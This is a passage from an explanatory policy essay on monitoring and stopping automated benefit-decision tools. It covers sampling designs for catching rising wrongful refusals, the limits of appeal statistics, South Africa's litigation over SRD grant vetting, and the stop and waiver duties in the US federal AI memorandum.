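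A tool's use can also change. Suppose Tool A scores how well each service suits a visitor, and demand for the agency's rent-deposit fund starts to exceed its budget. If a manager then sorts the fund's waiting list by those scores, a tool rated as low-stakes determines who waits longest, even though its code hasn't changed.

The American memorandum on federal AI use calls this a "significant modification", which includes a major change in a system's context, scope or purpose (Executive Office of the President). Agencies must plan in advance how they will reassess a high-impact system after such a change. But a manager may not realise that sorting a spreadsheet by score counts as one. The housing agency could restrict who can see the scores and ask each team twice a year what it uses them for.

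### A monthly check for Tool B

Continued testing is the most reliable way to notice these changes. Each month, experts re-decide a random sample of finished cases without seeing the original outcome, and the agency counts wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately. The sample has to include approvals, because otherwise the agency would never learn that the tool had started approving too many cases.

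Suppose 1% of applications end in a wrongful refusal, and the rate doubles to 2%. In a random monthly sample of 400 applications, experts would find about four wrongful refusals before the change and eight afterwards. The count also varies by chance, so the agency needs to set the limit for an alarm high enough to avoid frequent false alarms. If nine or more wrongful refusals triggered an alarm, a false alarm would occur about once every four years, but the agency would notice the doubling in only 41% of months.

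The agency can do better with the same number of cases by drawing 300 from the roughly 29,000 refusals a year and 100 from the approvals, because wrongful refusals occur only among refusals. Each limit in the table gives a false alarm about once every four or five years.

| Monthly sample | Wrongful refusals expected at 1% | Expected at 2% | Limit | Average time to notice the doubling | Extra wrongful refusals by then |
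|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random cases | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 months | 590 |
| 400 random cases | 4 | 8 | 9 | 2.5 months | 200 |
| 300 refusals and 100 approvals | 10 | 20 | 18 | 1.4 months | 120 |

The experts also need a few weeks to decide the cases. The doubling would go unnoticed for more than three months about one time in five with 400 random cases, but only about one time in 40 with the last design.

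At 100 dollars a case, the larger samples cost 30,000 dollars a month more than the smallest. The doubling causes 750,000 dollars a month in harm to families, so the last design would be worth its cost even if a doubling like this happened only once in ten years.

Detecting slower changes requires a limit on the total over a longer period. Over six months, experts would normally find about 62 wrongful refusals among the 1,800 refusals they checked. If the rate rose from 1% to 1.5%, they would find about 92, so a six-month limit of 80 would usually catch the change.

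The 100 approvals would normally include about three wrongful ones. With a limit of seven, a doubling of wrongful approvals would take around three months to detect. That delay is tolerable because the doubling would cost about 167,000 dollars a month. The agency should also count errors by group. The 300 refusals might include only 15 or 20 refugees, so it could pool several months of results or draw extra cases from that group.

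The agency should decide before launch what each result will trigger, because people who have spent two years on a project will find reasons to excuse a bad month. For wrongful refusals, the rules might be:

- 18 or more in one month: investigate the cause within a week.
- 18 or more in two consecutive months, or 25 in one month: suspend the recommended refusals and have officials decide those cases without them.
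- No proven repair within three months: withdraw that function.

The rules for approvals can be separate. If Tool B's approvals are still accurate, stopping them because of a problem with refusals would only make more people wait.

### Why appeals measure errors badly

Counting successful appeals would be cheaper. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (2025) makes about 13 million decisions a year that people can ask it to review, and receives about 6,200 requests, or fewer than one for every 2,000 decisions. It overturns the original decision in around 35% of these cases at the first stage, and considers this evidence that its process works well and corrects mistakes early.

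That may be true for people who ask for a review. In the year to June 2025, reviews changed about 2,600 decisions. If 1% of the 13 million decisions were wrong, reviews would have corrected just 2% of the errors. The error rate could be much lower, since many of these decisions are probably routine, but no one can tell from the review figures.

The same problem would arise with Tool B. Suppose the agency refuses 30,000 applications a year, 1% of those applicants appeal, and half of them win. A manager might report 150 errors, or 0.5% of refusals, which would be right if every wrongly refused family appealed and won. But the appeal figures would be the same if there were 1,500 wrongful refusals and only one in ten of those families appealed and won, or if there were 15,000, half of all refusals, and only one in 100 did.

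The families that the agency serves worst are probably the least likely to appeal. A refugee may not understand the letter, and an evicted family may never receive it. Those who do appeal often need help to win. In Northern Ireland in 2025-26, people with a representative won 72.3% of appeals about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and 61.4% of those about Universal Credit. Law Centre NI reports that these rates were much higher than the rates for unrepresented people, though representatives may take on stronger cases.

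Nobody appeals against receiving money, so wrongful approvals never appear in these figures. If Tool B started approving almost everyone, appeals would fall and the tool would seem to have improved.

Appeals are more useful for finding rare faults. A fault that affected 20 families a year would appear in the monthly samples only about two or three times a year, but a single well-argued appeal could show exactly what went wrong. Scottish ministers must report the number of appeals each year and state whether the process for deciding entitlement should change, according to the Scottish Government's progress report *Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018*, which counts 6,865 appeals in 2024-25. In its 2021-22 report, the Scottish Government decided to change how it handled competing claims for a child payment, after appeals from people who could not get it because a payment was already in place.

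### What makes an appeal a real remedy

In the earlier example, Tool B overstated a cleaner's household income by including her brother's pay. If an official refuses her application, she needs to know the income figure the agency used, and she must be able to send new evidence, such as her brother's current lease.

Someone who had no part in the refusal should then decide the case from scratch. Running Tool B again on the same papers would probably give the same answer, and an official who starts from the old recommendation may repeat the mistake.

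A successful appeal may come too late if the family loses its home while waiting. Suppose support is 500 dollars a month and appeals take three months. Paying all 300 appellants while they wait would cost 450,000 dollars, but half of that would go to families who win and are owed the money anyway. The other 225,000 dollars, paid to families who lose, would be the added cost of supporting the 150 eligible families during their appeals. More people might appeal if they were paid while waiting, so the agency should try this first with families at risk of eviction.

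Finally, the agency should correct every case with the same fault. The cleaner's appeal shows that Tool B can count the income of a person who has moved out. The agency can search its records for other refusals in which a payslip names someone outside the household, and reopen them without waiting for those families to appeal. Software errors are easier to find and correct in this way than human ones, provided the agency has kept the inputs and outputs.

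Under the American memorandum, agencies should avoid unnecessary burdens on people who appeal, but need not make payments during the appeal or search for similar cases.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 for adults without an income during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and software vetted them in two ways.

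The software searched government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It could refuse an applicant listed in one of them even if the record was out of date. It also checked how much money had entered the applicant's bank account that month, and refused the application if the total exceeded the income limit, later set at 624 rand, whatever the money was for. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out that a deposit could be a temporary loan or money received for somebody else. If the two checks conflicted, the bank check prevailed. None of this needed a trained model, so the American memorandum would probably not count the system as AI.

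Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, according to the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). A cut in the income limit, which the government later reversed, caused some of that fall. The two organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that outdated unemployment data led to the rejection of 35% of eligible people (4.5 million out of 13 million). That estimate is rough and predates the 2022 rules.

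In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled that both checks were unconstitutional. He agreed that the government needs safeguards against fraud, but held that they must be reasonable and fair. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and he called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the state's records up to date. The bank check could not distinguish income from other deposits, and the social security agency had itself called it a blunt instrument in its reports. He found that this check violated the rights to equality and social assistance, and that the government had kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money. He also struck down the online-only rule.

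The appeals process could not correct these errors. Under the regulations, people who appealed "may not" submit evidence that they had left out of their application, and the online form had no place for it. A man whose old job still appeared in a database could appeal, but could not send proof that the job had ended. The government conceded that the appeal was too narrow, and the judge deleted the word "not" from the rule. He added that even a broader appeal would take too long for people who needed the grant to buy food.

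The Citizen reported in 2024 that only about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals had succeeded. An official told the newspaper that most appellants now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results". If people stop appealing for that reason, a fall in appeals does not show whether decisions have improved.

A low success rate for appeals can mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeals process repeats their mistakes. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told the court that 99% of the million appeals made each month failed. If even one in ten appellants were eligible, the tribunal would be wrongly rejecting at least 90,000 appeals a month. The government's lawyer replied that applicants learn why they were refused and can correct the relevant database, which the tribunal then checks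 again. That helps only if the department that owns the database updates it in time.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on August 25, 2026, but had not ruled by November 25 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends such an order, so the vetting rules have presumably stayed in force for the almost two years since the High Court rejected them. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028.

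### The American duty to stop

American federal agencies must safely stop any high-impact use of AI that does not follow the memorandum's minimum practices. They also need a plan to suspend a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and must stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough. The memorandum does not define an appropriate level, so an agency still needs numerical limits like those for Tool B.

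To use the exemption for small, short pilots, an agency must also track each pilot's certification centrally and follow the minimum practices where practicable. People must be able to opt in and out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. These conditions are sensible, but the memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. A pilot of Tool B on 5% of applications would cover 5,000 people a year, and the tool would wrongly recommend refusing about 150 of them. The agency should therefore set an end date and have an official check every refusal during the pilot.

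The agency's chief AI officer, but nobody more junior, can waive an individual practice. The officer must justify each waiver in writing for the particular system, report it to the White House budget office within 30 days and certify it again every year.

Agencies are applying this waiver power differently. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's new policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's directive, even for prohibited uses. High-impact uses should still need the written justification, because the department's policy cannot cancel the government-wide memorandum, but a prohibition gives the public much less protection if one official can lift it.

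An agency can also avoid the duty by deciding that a use is not high-impact, as some did around the April 2026 deadline. In August the federal personnel agency advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). If such a tool performed badly, the duty to discontinue it would not apply.

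### Why stopping is hard

South Africa's government told the appeal court that payments would stop if the court changed the vetting, because the whole programme would need a redesign. Its lawyer added that staff could never replace a system that handles 15 million people a month.

The first concern is serious, since a sudden halt could hurt people who already receive the grant. But the government could keep paying people whom the software approves and have officials review only the disputed refusals. At ten minutes each, a million appeals a month would need about 1,300 full-time officials, which is a lot but far fewer than it would take to decide every application by hand.

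The housing agency would face a smaller version of this problem. It employs about seven officials to check Tool B's refusals, and each check takes 20 minutes. If deciding a case without the tool takes 40 minutes, handling all 100,000 applications would take about 44 officials. With seven, the backlog would grow by about 7,000 applications a month, roughly 4,900 of them from eligible households. Switching off the tool could easily do more harm than the 83 extra wrongful refusals a month that prompted the shutdown.

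Suspending only the recommended refusals would require about 14 officials, seven more than the agency has. It could borrow the extra seven from other teams if officials there still knew how to decide a case. The agency could preserve that skill by having officials decide a random 5% of applications without the tool. This would take about two full-time officials and would also let the agency check each month whether the tool was still doing better than people.

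Contracts can also make it hard to stop using a tool. If the agency has paid for five years in advance, or only the vendor can read its case records, managers will be reluctant to switch the tool off. The American memorandum advises agencies to consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor and to keep sufficient rights to their data. The housing agency should also insist on a right to suspend payments when the tool breaches its limits, and on access to the previous version. If an update caused the problem, the agency could go back to the old model in an afternoon, whereas hiring officials would take months.

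Budgets can be another obstacle. When fewer South Africans qualified for the grant, the Treasury cut its budget from 44 billion rand to 36 billion. Paying people the software had wrongly refused would then look like new spending, even though they had been entitled to the money. The housing agency can reduce this problem by basing its budget on the number of eligible households estimated from the monthly samples, rather than the number it approved last year.
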